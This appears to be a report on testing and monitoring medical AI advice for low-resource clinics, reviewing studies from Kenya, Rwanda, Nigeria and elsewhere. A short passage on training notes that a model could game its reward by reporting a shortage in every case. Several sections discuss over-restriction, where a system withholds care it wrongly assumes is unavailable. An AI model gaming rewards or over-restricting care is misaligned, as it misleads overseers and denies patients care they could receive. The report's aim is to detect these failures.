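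Training can also go wrong. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could collapse when every attempt earned a negative reward, because the model had no success to learn from. Adding a correct answer to the attempts made training more stable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on small models, the habit of disclosing failure was unstable under reinforcement learning. A developer who teaches a model to admit failure should therefore check that the habit survives later training.

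Developers could use the method of Cheng and colleagues to adapt this training to clinics. They would find an item that all the standard treatment plans for a condition need and remove it from the site description. The model would earn a reward for naming the missing item and proposing the best plan possible without it. The training would also need cases where the item is in stock, with a penalty for claiming that it is missing. Otherwise the model could earn its reward by reporting a shortage in every case.

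## Testing whether recommendations are feasible before use

Before patients depend on a system, a team can test whether it uses its site description by giving it the same case with descriptions of several differently equipped sites. The plan should change when a missing item matters to the patient and stay the same when it doesn't. Few published evaluations of medical AI do this. Most ask experts whether an answer is good in general, or suitable for Kenya or Rwanda, which is weak evidence that a particular clinic could carry out what it recommends.

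### The same case at several sites

The team takes real cases from the site, removes identifying details and writes one version of each. It then pairs each case with several site descriptions that differ in a single entry, so a consistent change in the AI's recommendation must come from that entry. In this invented example, a child with severe pneumonia and low blood oxygen arrives at a small hospital.

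| Site description | Best plan | Mistakes to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, injectable antibiotics and X-ray all available | Treat on the ward with oxygen and injected antibiotics | Transferring the child as if there were no oxygen |
| Same, but the oxygen concentrator is broken | Give the first antibiotic dose and transfer immediately | Keeping oxygen in the plan |
| Same as the top row, but no X-ray machine | Same as the top row | Ordering an X-ray, or transferring the child to get one |
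| Same as the top row, but the oxygen entry is a month old | Ask whether the concentrator works | Assuming either answer |

Before anyone runs the system, a local clinician and the staff who manage the inventory agree on which plans are feasible for each case-site pair, and which of those is best. If they decided after seeing the system's answer, its fluency might sway them.

The team then runs the system as staff will use it, with the same prompts, documents and checks, and starts a new conversation each time. Two local graders, a storekeeper and a clinician, read every answer without knowing which version of the system produced it. The storekeeper knows whether a drug is on the shelf, and the clinician can judge whether the plan as a whole is safe. Graders need a rule for optional steps. For example, "Take a blood culture if you can" shouldn't count as infeasible if the plan works without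 the culture.

A test can miss serious failures if its cases are poorly chosen. Ramaswamy, Te and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases under 16 sets of circumstances each, for 960 responses. Its most dangerous mistakes came at the two extremes of urgency. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies, and told patients with impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. A test of only moderately ill patients would have missed most of these mistakes. A feasibility test likewise needs cases in which the missing item could decide whether the patient lives, such as giving fluids rapidly where there is no ventilator, even if the clinic sees few of them.

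### Four measures

The rate of infeasible recommendations is the share of answers with at least one essential step that the site cannot carry out.

The rate of over-restriction is the share of answers that omit a better, available option because the system wrongly assumed scarcity. The team should calculate it only over pairs where such an option exists. Including sites that have almost nothing would make the rate look low because there is little to omit.

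The benefit lost is how much worse the patient can expect to do than under a*, the best course of action that the site can carry out:

benefit lost = E[U | a*, x, s] − E[U | a, x, s]

Here x is the patient, s is the site, and a is what staff would do if they tried to follow the answer. In the earlier example, drug A needs monitoring and drug B is weaker. If the system recommends A with monitoring at a clinic that has none, and staff give A anyway, the chance of surviving with the disease controlled is 0.49 instead of 0.54, a loss of 0.05. If the system recommends B at a clinic that has monitoring, the loss is 0.14. The loss from over-restriction is nearly three times as large here, and a team that counted only infeasible advice would miss it. Graders will often have to estimate these benefits roughly, but even with a scale of "no loss", "some loss" and "could be fatal", they can distinguish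 a missing cough syrup from a missing ventilator.

The last measure covers pairs in which an entry that could change the plan is unknown or out of date. It is the share of answers in which the system asks about that entry, or gives a plan for each possibility, before recommending a single plan. The team should also count unnecessary questions.

The team has to report all four measures together, because a system can do well on any one of them while doing badly on others. A system that refers every patient will rarely recommend anything impossible, but it will withhold much of the available care. One that assumes every site has everything will never over-restrict, and one that asks about every item in the storeroom will never miss the one that matters.

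### What no failures in 200 cases can show

Suppose the system gives no infeasible recommendations in 200 cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases.

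Infeasible recommendations can matter in a busy system even if they occur in only 1.5% of consultations. Clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, used AI Consult in 36,670 consultations over three months in 2024. At that rate, about 550 of these consultations, or six a day, would have included an infeasible recommendation.

Paired cases also tell the team less than the same number of unrelated ones, because a system that misunderstands a case at one site will probably misunderstand it at the others. With m answers per case and a correlation of ρ between them, n answers are worth about

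n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 200 answers come from 50 cases at four sites each, and ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 80, and the upper limit rises to 3.7%. Running the same pair 20 times shows how consistent the system is, but reveals little about other cases.

Grading accounts for most of the cost of testing. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues paid senior doctors in Rwanda $9.17 for each answer they evaluated, while a model's answer cost less than half a cent. At that price, having two doctors grade each answer would cost about $3,700 for 200 answers and $55,000 for 3,000. Software can do some of the grading by comparing the drugs and tests in each answer with the inventory, which leaves people to judge safety and over-restriction in a smaller sample. But if the system already uses the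 same software to check its answers, the test will miss the same errors.

### GPT-5 and global health context

The clearest published figures on adjusting to local conditions come from OpenAI. Its HealthBench benchmark consists of realistic health conversations and scoring criteria that doctors wrote. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes a part of the benchmark that counts failures to adjust when the global health context is ambiguous. That context includes which diseases are common, what standard care looks like and what care people can get. At least two physicians validated each example. OpenAI reported these failure rates in August 2025:

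| Model | Failed to adjust |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| o1 | 7.1% |
| o3 | 6.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking | None detected |

This is a large improvement in what a model does without a site description. But the system card doesn't say how many conversations the zero is based on. If there were 200, the true rate could still be 1.5%. The result also applies only to the slower reasoning model. The faster gpt-5-main, which answered most questions in ChatGPT at the time, failed about one time in 19.

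The benchmark also tests a different skill from the paired-case test, namely recognising that the right answer depends on where the user is. A model could do this perfectly and still overlook a broken concentrator reported in a site description.

OpenAI's later results are less specific. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison of 3,500 responses to health conversations. Doctors judged that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model released in May 2026, failed to tailor its answers to local healthcare less often than older models did, and less often than other doctors who answered with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The announcement's text doesn't give the rates. For GPT-6 Astra, the software company Vellum reports a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This score covers health performance overall, so it could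 rise even if the model got no better at tailoring answers to local healthcare.

### Seven problems in 1,469 Kenyan records

Real consultations are a harder test in some ways, because clinicians write hurried notes full of local abbreviations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors practising in Kenya review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. A Penda clinician had used the first version of AI Consult in each one.

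The reviewers found only seven responses (0.5%) with problems of context. Two made an unsuccessful attempt to adapt to the patient's circumstances, two made no attempt, and three were inappropriate for the culture or setting. They judged that 99% of responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines.

Potentially harmful advice was more common, appearing in 115 responses (7.8%), most often as an unsuitable medicine (54) or a missed diagnosis (37). Reviewers rated the potential harm as major in 37 responses, though one reviewer accounted for ten of these. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgement and most were omissions, such as failing to correct a mistake in the clinician's own notes. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases, so a team can't rely on staff to filter out bad recommendations.

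Clinicians who used the tool told Obong'o and colleagues that it sometimes suggested unavailable drugs or tests, and that its advice could differ slightly from the Kenyan protocol on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines. Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care, and they give unavailable tests and drugs as examples.

The two accounts are compatible, mainly because the reviewers had limited information about local constraints. They found no constraint that called for an adapted response in 1,153 of the records (78%), so there was little chance of finding a failure to adapt in those. Among the other 316, the seven problems amount to 2.2%, more than four times the overall rate. The reviewers worked from the patient's record and the model's answer, and clinicians seldom record there that the pharmacy has run out of something.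 A doctor from elsewhere in Kenya might notice a recommendation for a drug that nobody sells in the country but miss one for a test that a particular clinic's laboratory doesn't run.

Reviewers also counted some errors of context under other headings. The model treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also expanded "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". Reviewers counted both errors as hallucinations. On a separate question about whether the model's diagnostic reasoning suited the patient's clinical and social context, they rated 78 responses partly out of line and seven completely out of line. A team that wants one figure for local fit has to decide in advance which of these errors to include.

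Rare problems also become familiar to people who use a tool every day. Obong’o and colleagues counted 56,050 visits with AI Consult over eight months. If 0.5% had a context problem, that would be about 280 visits, or about 17 at each clinic, which is enough for staff to remember. The interviews also covered all four prompts, while the record review covered only the longest, which made up 15% of uses.

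The review is good evidence that visible problems of context were uncommon at Penda, whose urban clinics have laboratories, imaging and fairly complete supplies. It is much weaker evidence about a rural health post. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4o, which failed to adjust in 13.7% of OpenAI's examples. Much of the gap between that figure and the review's 0.5% probably comes from the choice of cases, since OpenAI selected conversations in which context mattered, while most of Penda's records contained nothing for the model to adjust to. Penda's prompt also described the local setting.

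### Did the Rwandan and Kenyan studies score feasibility?

Two larger comparisons of models with African clinicians included local resources in their scoring, but neither scored feasibility on its own.

In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded spoken questions based on their typical patients, and 5,609 of the questions passed a quality check. Rutunda and colleagues had five models, as well as local doctors and nurses, answer them. Senior doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 scales from 1 to 5. The best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5, and every model scored higher overall than the clinicians.

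One of the 11 scales was "understanding of local context", which covered regional, cultural and resource-specific factors together. An answer could score well for recognising that malaria is common in the district and still recommend a drug that the health worker can't get. Hospital doctors rated the answers, without input from the people who would have to carry out the advice. Checking feasibility directly might have been fairly easy, because Rwanda's government defines 14 packages of work for community health workers. Graders could have compared each recommended step with those packages and the supplies that come with them.

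*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Kenya, using 507 cases written by nurses in three counties. Six family physicians rated answers from five models and 51 doctors, most of whom had less than a year's experience. On the scale for cultural, regional and resource-specific factors, OpenAI's o3 averaged 4.86 and the doctors averaged 4.33.

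These scores can't establish that o3's advice was more feasible. Each model was prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya advising a community nurse, but the prompt described no particular facility. With only the country to go on, a model couldn't take into account whether the nurse had oxygen, so a score near 5 must mostly reflect how suitable the answer sounded for Kenya in general. The raters also agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about o3's answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, depending on what they were rating.

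The scoring may even have penalised more realistic advice. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The doctors did worst on omitting critical information, averaging 2.58. Some of those omissions were probably real mistakes, but a doctor who leaves out a scan because no nearby clinic has a scanner loses the same marks as one who forgot it. Graders with an inventory of local resources could have distinguished these cases. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that low scores may reflect sensible adjustment to the supply of medicines, patients' costs and workload.

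### Checking whether a benchmark fits the clinic

A clinic that can't afford its own test may have to rely on someone else's. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge whether the results will apply there. It distinguishes task assumptions, about whether the test conversations resemble real ones, from outcome assumptions, about what people do with the answers. A team can check task assumptions by collecting a sample of real conversations. Checking outcome assumptions requires observing what users decide, and often what happens to patients, so a benchmark alone isn't enough.

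Raman and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which members of the public used language models to help identify the condition in written medical scenarios. Given a complete description written by a doctor, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the question and to 64% when the information came out over a conversation. When real users had to reach their own conclusion with the model's help, 34% got it right. They attribute the first 31 percentage points of the drop to task assumptions and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions.

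The split is only a rough guide because it comes from a single trial. The 30 points are what remained after the two task assumptions, so they include any other difference between the test and real use. Still, it shows that a model's accuracy on tidy cases can be a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

Raman and colleagues suggest that whoever builds a benchmark should publish a "BenchmarkCard", a short list of factual answers about how the test works. A clinic then adds a column on whether each assumption holds there. This is how a card for the Kenyan vignette study might look to the invented rural clinic described earlier:

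| Question | Kenyan vignette study | Does it hold at the rural clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Nurses in three Kenyan counties | Largely, since a nurse will use the system |
| What does the model know about the site? | That it is in Kenya | No, it will have a site description |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | No, the nurse can answer questions |
| Who makes the decision? | Nobody acts on the answer | No, the nurse decides |
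| What does the score measure? | Physicians' ratings of the answer | No, the clinic needs to know whether the nurse can carry out the plan |

The study would help the clinic choose a model with sound medical knowledge, but would provide almost no information about whether its recommendations are feasible. A paired-case test with local descriptions fixes the problem in the second row. The clinic can fix the third by having nurses type their own questions and answer the model's questions, including with "I don't know". Even with a well-designed test, the problems in the last two rows will remain partly unresolved until staff use the system with patients.

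Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions. Still, filling in five rows takes about an hour, and in this case it would stop a clinic from treating a score of 4.86 out of 5 as evidence that a model's recommendations account for what the clinic has in stock.

### Does the model guess that a patient is poor?

A model may restrict its advice because of who the patient seems to be, even when the site has all the necessary resources. An ordinary feasibility test would miss this if all its patients had similar names and addresses.

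In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven commercial models to write a referral and treatment plan for a five-year-old boy whose asthma was not controlled by his current medicine. The medical facts stayed the same, but the boy was named either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, a name more common among Black Americans, and lived either in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, or in Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. Each model wrote 20 plans for each combination of name and place, for a total of 560. The researchers then counted words about insurance, cost and financial help, and checked whether each plan recommended a social worker, case manager or similar guide.

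| Patient | Financial terms per 1,000 words | Plans recommending a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.0 | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.9 | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.7 | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.5 | 77.9% |

In the main analysis, changing the boy's address to Indianola multiplied the rate of financial terms by 2.40, and changing his name to DeShawn multiplied it by 1.47. The address may justify some of the difference, because a family in rural Mississippi probably lives further from a specialist. The effect of the name is much harder to justify, because a name carries no information about what the local hospital can do or what this family can pay.

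The effect of the name is also less certain. When the researchers averaged the 20 plans in each group, to allow for the similarity of plans from the same model, the difference between the names could have been due to chance. Talking about money is also not the same as withholding treatment. Every plan named a leading hospital or specialist centre first, so there was no sign that the models sent DeShawn somewhere worse. But small differences can't be detected with a measure on which every plan gets the top score. Offering a social worker might well help a family, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that any patient would have been harmed.

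A team can adapt the design to measure over-restriction directly by keeping the case and site description fixed and changing only details that hint at wealth or background, such as the patient's name, home district or occupation. Local staff should choose these details, because the names that suggest poverty or ethnicity in Kampala differ from those in California. Graders then compare the recommended treatments, not the wording. Because the site can offer each patient the same care, the rate of over-restriction should not vary with these details.

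Small differences take many answers to detect. If the system withheld a better option from 5% of patients with one kind of name and 10% of those with another, the team would need about 430 independent answers for each kind of name to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Liu and colleagues had 280 answers for each name.

Ability to pay affects which plans are feasible, so a model told to ignore money could recommend treatments the family can't afford. The team can instead run each pair again with the family's budget stated. If the treatments now match, the model was inferring the family's budget from the name, and the system should ask about cost before recommending anything. If they still differ, budget doesn't fully explain the difference, and the team should remove the name from the model's input.

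## Measuring what happens once the system is in use

Tests before use can show that a site is able to carry out a recommendation. But a patient benefits only if the health worker also accepts the advice, the item is in stock that day, the patient can pay, someone carries out the plan, and the plan works. Few studies follow advice that far. Only five of the 11 studies in the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported results for patients.

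### From advice to benefit

Suppose a system recommends tablets for high blood pressure. Health workers accept the advice for 90% of patients. The pharmacy has the tablets for 70% of those patients, 80% of that group can pay, and 60% of those who can pay take the tablets as prescribed:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

Only about 30 patients in 100 take the tablets, even before anyone asks whether they work.

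Each figure applies only to patients who got past the previous link, so a clinic has to follow the same patients through every link. Separate surveys of stock and income would miss how the links affect each other. *Managing hypertension in rural Uganda* describes a hospital where drugs are free when the pharmacy has them. When they run out, patients pay full price at a private pharmacy or, more often, go without. In the second half of 2017, the common blood pressure drugs captopril and nifedipine were each in stock on only 56% of days.

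| Link | What to record | What a low figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | The recommendation, the worker's decision and the reason for any change | The advice is wrong, unclear or too late |
| Item in stock | What the pharmacy dispensed or the laboratory ran, and the stock that day | The site description is out of date, or supply has failed |
| Patient can pay | The price, and whether the patient left without the item because of it | The system does not ask about cost |
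| Action done | Tablets taken, results returned, arrival at the referral hospital | The plan is too hard to follow |
| Action works | Symptoms, blood pressure, admission or death by a set date | The diagnosis is wrong or the treatment is weak |

The reason a recommendation fails matters as much as how often it fails. *Health service access and utilization among Syrian refugees in Jordan* found that, among people who had not obtained their prescribed medicines, 51.6% said the main reason was that the public facility had run out, and 39.8% said it was that the household could not afford them. More up-to-date stock records would help only the first group. A shortage can also look like a patient's failure to take tablets. *Coping mechanisms to drug stock-outs among patients seeking mental healthcare* found that patients at a Ugandan psychiatric hospital who could not afford to buy out-of-stock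 drugs elsewhere skipped doses or turned to unconventional treatments.

The last link is the hardest to measure, but leaving it out can hide over-restriction. Suppose the tablets control blood pressure in 70% of the patients who take them, while a second drug costs the same and is always in stock but controls it in only 55%.

| The system recommends | Patients who take a drug | Blood pressure controlled |
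|---|---|---|
| The first drug, always | 30% | 21% |
| The first drug if in stock, otherwise the second | 43% | 28% |
| The second drug, always | 43% | 24% |

A clinic that measured only whether patients took their tablets would rate the last two systems equally, even though the third withholds the better drug from patients who could have had it.

### The Kenyan trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of the second version of AI Consult, Penda Health's decision support tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with the tool (52 officers) or without it (51). Both groups used the same electronic record. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

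Research assistants phoned patients after three days and again after 14, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which events counted.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, meaning no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The physicians linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

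The raw and adjusted results point in different directions. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups worked at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, for example because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly measures the clinics. This invented example shows how that can reverse a result:

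| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because most of the patients it is used for are at the clinic where failures are more common.

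The trial's main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, which makes the adjusted figure the better guide. But the result changed direction after adjustment, so it deserves less confidence. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Korom and colleagues did in an earlier study at Penda, would have reduced the problem.

### Why better plans may not produce better outcomes

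The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Ratings of diagnoses improved by a similar amount.

One reason the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failure is that treatment would have failed for few patients anyway. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

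Officers also often did not follow the tool's advice in full. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings, they followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The physicians rated 92% of these alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so bad advice explains little of the failure to follow it. The trial's outcomes did not include whether patients obtained or took their medicines, so they would not show failures at either step.

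Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. In the same Michigan Public article, which NPR produced, a clinical officer describes a four-month-old with what seemed to be a cold. The tool flagged the baby's fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The diagnosis could matter greatly to the child without changing a two-week count of treatment failures.

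The better ratings may also partly reflect better writing, because reviewers judged the plans from the records and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the cost of running the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

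### Checking plans against physicians and laboratory tests in Nigeria

Reviewers who see only the record cannot know what the health worker failed to notice or write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a second clinician examine every patient. The study covered 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025.

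A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient first and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The physician rated the worker's plans from before and after the model's comments, without being told which was which. Because each patient had both plans, differences between patients could not distort the comparison.

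Because of a software error, physicians initially always saw the original plan before the revised one, so the ratings come from about 450 later patients. Physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from about eight to ten per 100 patients.

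The laboratory results were mixed too. After the model's comments, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming malaria before treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. Workers also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection, and only one test in each group was positive. At about 50 cents each, the added tests might still be worthwhile, but the model was poor at identifying the patients who needed testing. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more appropriate.

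Workers had little success separating good advice from bad. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and workers followed 34% of them. They followed 37% of the changes that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Another model, GPT-5, classified the changes, and the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. But the result is consistent with the Kenyan record review by Agweyu and colleagues, which found that clinicians often followed harmful advice. A high acceptance rate is therefore not, on its own, a sign of success.

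Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physician had seen serious problems or large changes in the plans. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only four points, which could be due to chance. The disagreement seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model helped workers to identify. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more treatment would work for them. The study cannot show which explanation is right, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan ratings, which also came from records.

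In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is fair for this tool, but today's models are considerably stronger than those of early 2025, and their better medical knowledge should improve their choice of tests.

### A trial of the site description itself

Neither study isolates the effect of conditioning advice on resources. The Kenyan trial compared care without a model to care with a model whose prompt described Penda, and the Nigerian study compared plans before and after a model commented on them. Even a large benefit in either study could have come from the model's general medical knowledge. Both studies also took place in urban clinics with access to a laboratory and pharmacy, where describing the site would change less of the advice.

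To isolate the effect of the site description, a trial would use the same model, instructions and screen in both groups, but give the description to only one. In the other group, the model would receive only the country and type of facility. Both groups would keep any check that blocks treatments known to be dangerous when the support they need is missing. Keeping the check would shrink the difference between the groups, but removing it would put patients at risk.

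Deciding what to randomise is harder. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of software alerts at a New York health system. The study randomised a flu vaccine alert by patient and a smoking alert by practice. Randomising by patient gives the most precise comparison, but a nurse who learns from one patient's screen that a drug has run out will remember it when treating the next. Randomising by practice avoids this but can produce unequal groups. Before anything changed in the smoking experiment, staff in one group acted on 26% of alerts, compared with 21% in the other two. A reasonable compromise is to switch whole clinics between the two versions each month in random order, so that each clinic can be compared with itself.

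The software should generate both versions' advice at every visit, log both and show only one. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* did something similar by logging alerts for its control group without displaying them. Researchers could then focus on the visits where the two plans differ. Suppose the site description changes the plan at 10% of visits and raises the share of those patients who get their treatment from 50% to 80%. Across all visits, the share might rise from 70% to 73%, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 7,100 visits. If the trial analyzed only the visits where the plans differ, it would need about 72 of them, or roughly 720 visits in all. Both figures would have to be larger to allow for similarities between patients at the same clinic.

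The main outcome must matter to patients and depend directly enough on the advice for the trial to detect an effect. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty, since deaths matter most but have many other causes. A suitable outcome for this trial is the share of patients who receive, within a week, the best treatment the site could have given them. Local clinicians would judge this without knowing which version of the advice the health worker saw. Counting completed treatments instead would reward a system that always recommended whatever was cheap and plentiful. The trial should also record treatment failures, admissions and deaths to check safety.

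### Routine monitoring

Most clinics will never run a trial, but they can check for advice that patients can't follow. They can start by counting unfilled prescriptions, comparing what the health worker prescribed with what the pharmacy dispensed and noting whether stock or cost was the reason for any difference. In southern Ethiopia, *Availability, affordability, and associated factors of essential medicines* found that 58.1% of patients could not pay for their prescribed medicines even though average availability was fairly high, so a stock count alone would have missed most of the problem.

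Tracking referrals similarly requires matching the clinic's list against the hospital's arrivals. If the hospital cannot share its list, someone has to phone the patients. In Korom and colleagues' study, Penda's routine calls eight days after a visit reached only about 39% of patients. The later trial lost fewer than 1% to follow-up because its staff kept calling every day. A clinic with little time will learn more from repeatedly calling 50 randomly chosen patients than from calling 500 once, because the hardest patients to reach may be those who never got to the hospital.

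When health workers override advice, the system should prompt them for a reason, with a few one-tap options such as "not in stock", "patient can't pay" and "medically wrong". Asking for a written explanation may discourage reports. In the Nigerian study, workers had to document any error they reported. They reported errors for 0.5% of patients, yet more than half of the workers said in an exit survey that the model's advice had contained errors.

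Penda tracks the share of visits that end with a red alert still unresolved. Among officers with the tool, that share fell from 35–40% to 20% after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. This measure is useful but risky at a poorly supplied site. An alert may stay red because the clinic cannot follow the recommendation, and a nurse whose manager is watching her score might order a test the clinic cannot provide just to clear the alert. Overrides for lack of stock or money should not count against staff.

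For the last count, software can list each week every recommendation the system made for an item that was out of stock, and how long the system took to stop recommending it. The software should also check whether the system recommends the item again once it is restocked, because patients miss available treatment if the system still avoids a drug two weeks after a delivery. The Ugandan hypertension clinic has a low-tech way to collect the stock records needed for these checks. Before each session, staff check the pharmacy's stock and give every prescriber a copy of the list.

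### When to pause the system

Some events should stop the relevant advice immediately, even if they happen only once. One is serious harm, or a near miss, after staff followed advice that depended on support the site lacked. Another is a failure in the stock or staffing records that a dangerous treatment depends on. A third is a change to the model, prompt or software that nobody has tested on the site's own cases. Such faults occur even under close supervision. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some officers who were not supposed to have it.

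Other problems show up only as a rising rate, so the team needs to set a limit in advance. Suppose staff check 50 answers a week, and 2% normally contain an essential step that the site cannot carry out. Pausing the system whenever they find four or more would cause about one false alarm a year. If the true rate jumped to 10%, the chance of a pause in the first week would be about 75%. A rise in unfilled prescriptions or missed referrals should prompt an investigation before any pause, because the cause may be a new fee or a flooded road rather than the system.

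Someone also needs the authority to act on these signals. An independent safety board could recommend suspending the Kenyan trial, and researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. A district could give this role to a senior clinician who does not depend on the software's success.

Pausing the system also has drawbacks at a clinic where the nurse has no one else to ask. If the fault affects only advice on oxygen, the system can stop giving that advice and direct her to the printed protocol and a phone number, while continuing to help with malaria. Before restarting, the team should rerun the cases that exposed the fault, including versions in which the item is in stock, because a hurried fix for infeasible advice can easily make the system too restrictive.

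## Deciding what to say about care that is unavailable

Once a system can recommend the best treatment a clinic can provide, someone has to decide whether it should also mention better treatments that the clinic lacks. Hearing about a drug that nobody nearby can supply may only distress a patient. But if the system never mentions the drug, the people who could pay for it may never learn that anyone needed it. Doctors and ethicists argued about this long before medical AI, most fiercely over tuberculosis and HIV.

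### The case for fitting advice to the site

The case rests on three premises. People can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, so advice to give oxygen is no use to a nurse who has none. Advice she can't follow also takes up her time, and after enough of it, she may start to ignore the software's good warnings. Copying only part of a rich hospital's treatment can also kill patients, as the Zambian sepsis trial showed.

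These premises support recommending care the clinic can provide, but they don't justify leaving other care unmentioned. For example, the nurse's health ministry may be able to buy an oxygen concentrator even if she cannot.

Persad and Emanuel (2017), in *The Case for Resource Sensitivity*, also argue on moral grounds for cheaper care, even when it works less well. They imagine a doctor who screens women for cervical cancer in both Chicago and Botswana. In Chicago she sends a cell sample to a laboratory for two tests. In Botswana she applies acetic acid to the cervix, looks for abnormal patches and freezes any suspicious ones. The simpler method costs much less, needs no laboratory and gives a result during the visit.

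In a hypothetical example, a programme has $10,000 to treat 500 patients. One drug costs $100 per patient and cures 90% of those who take it, and another costs $20 and cures 60%. The expensive drug would cure 90 people and leave 400 untreated, while the cheap one would cure 300. If there were only 100 patients, the expensive drug would cure 90 instead of 60, and the cheap one would be better only if the $8,000 it saved could do more good elsewhere.

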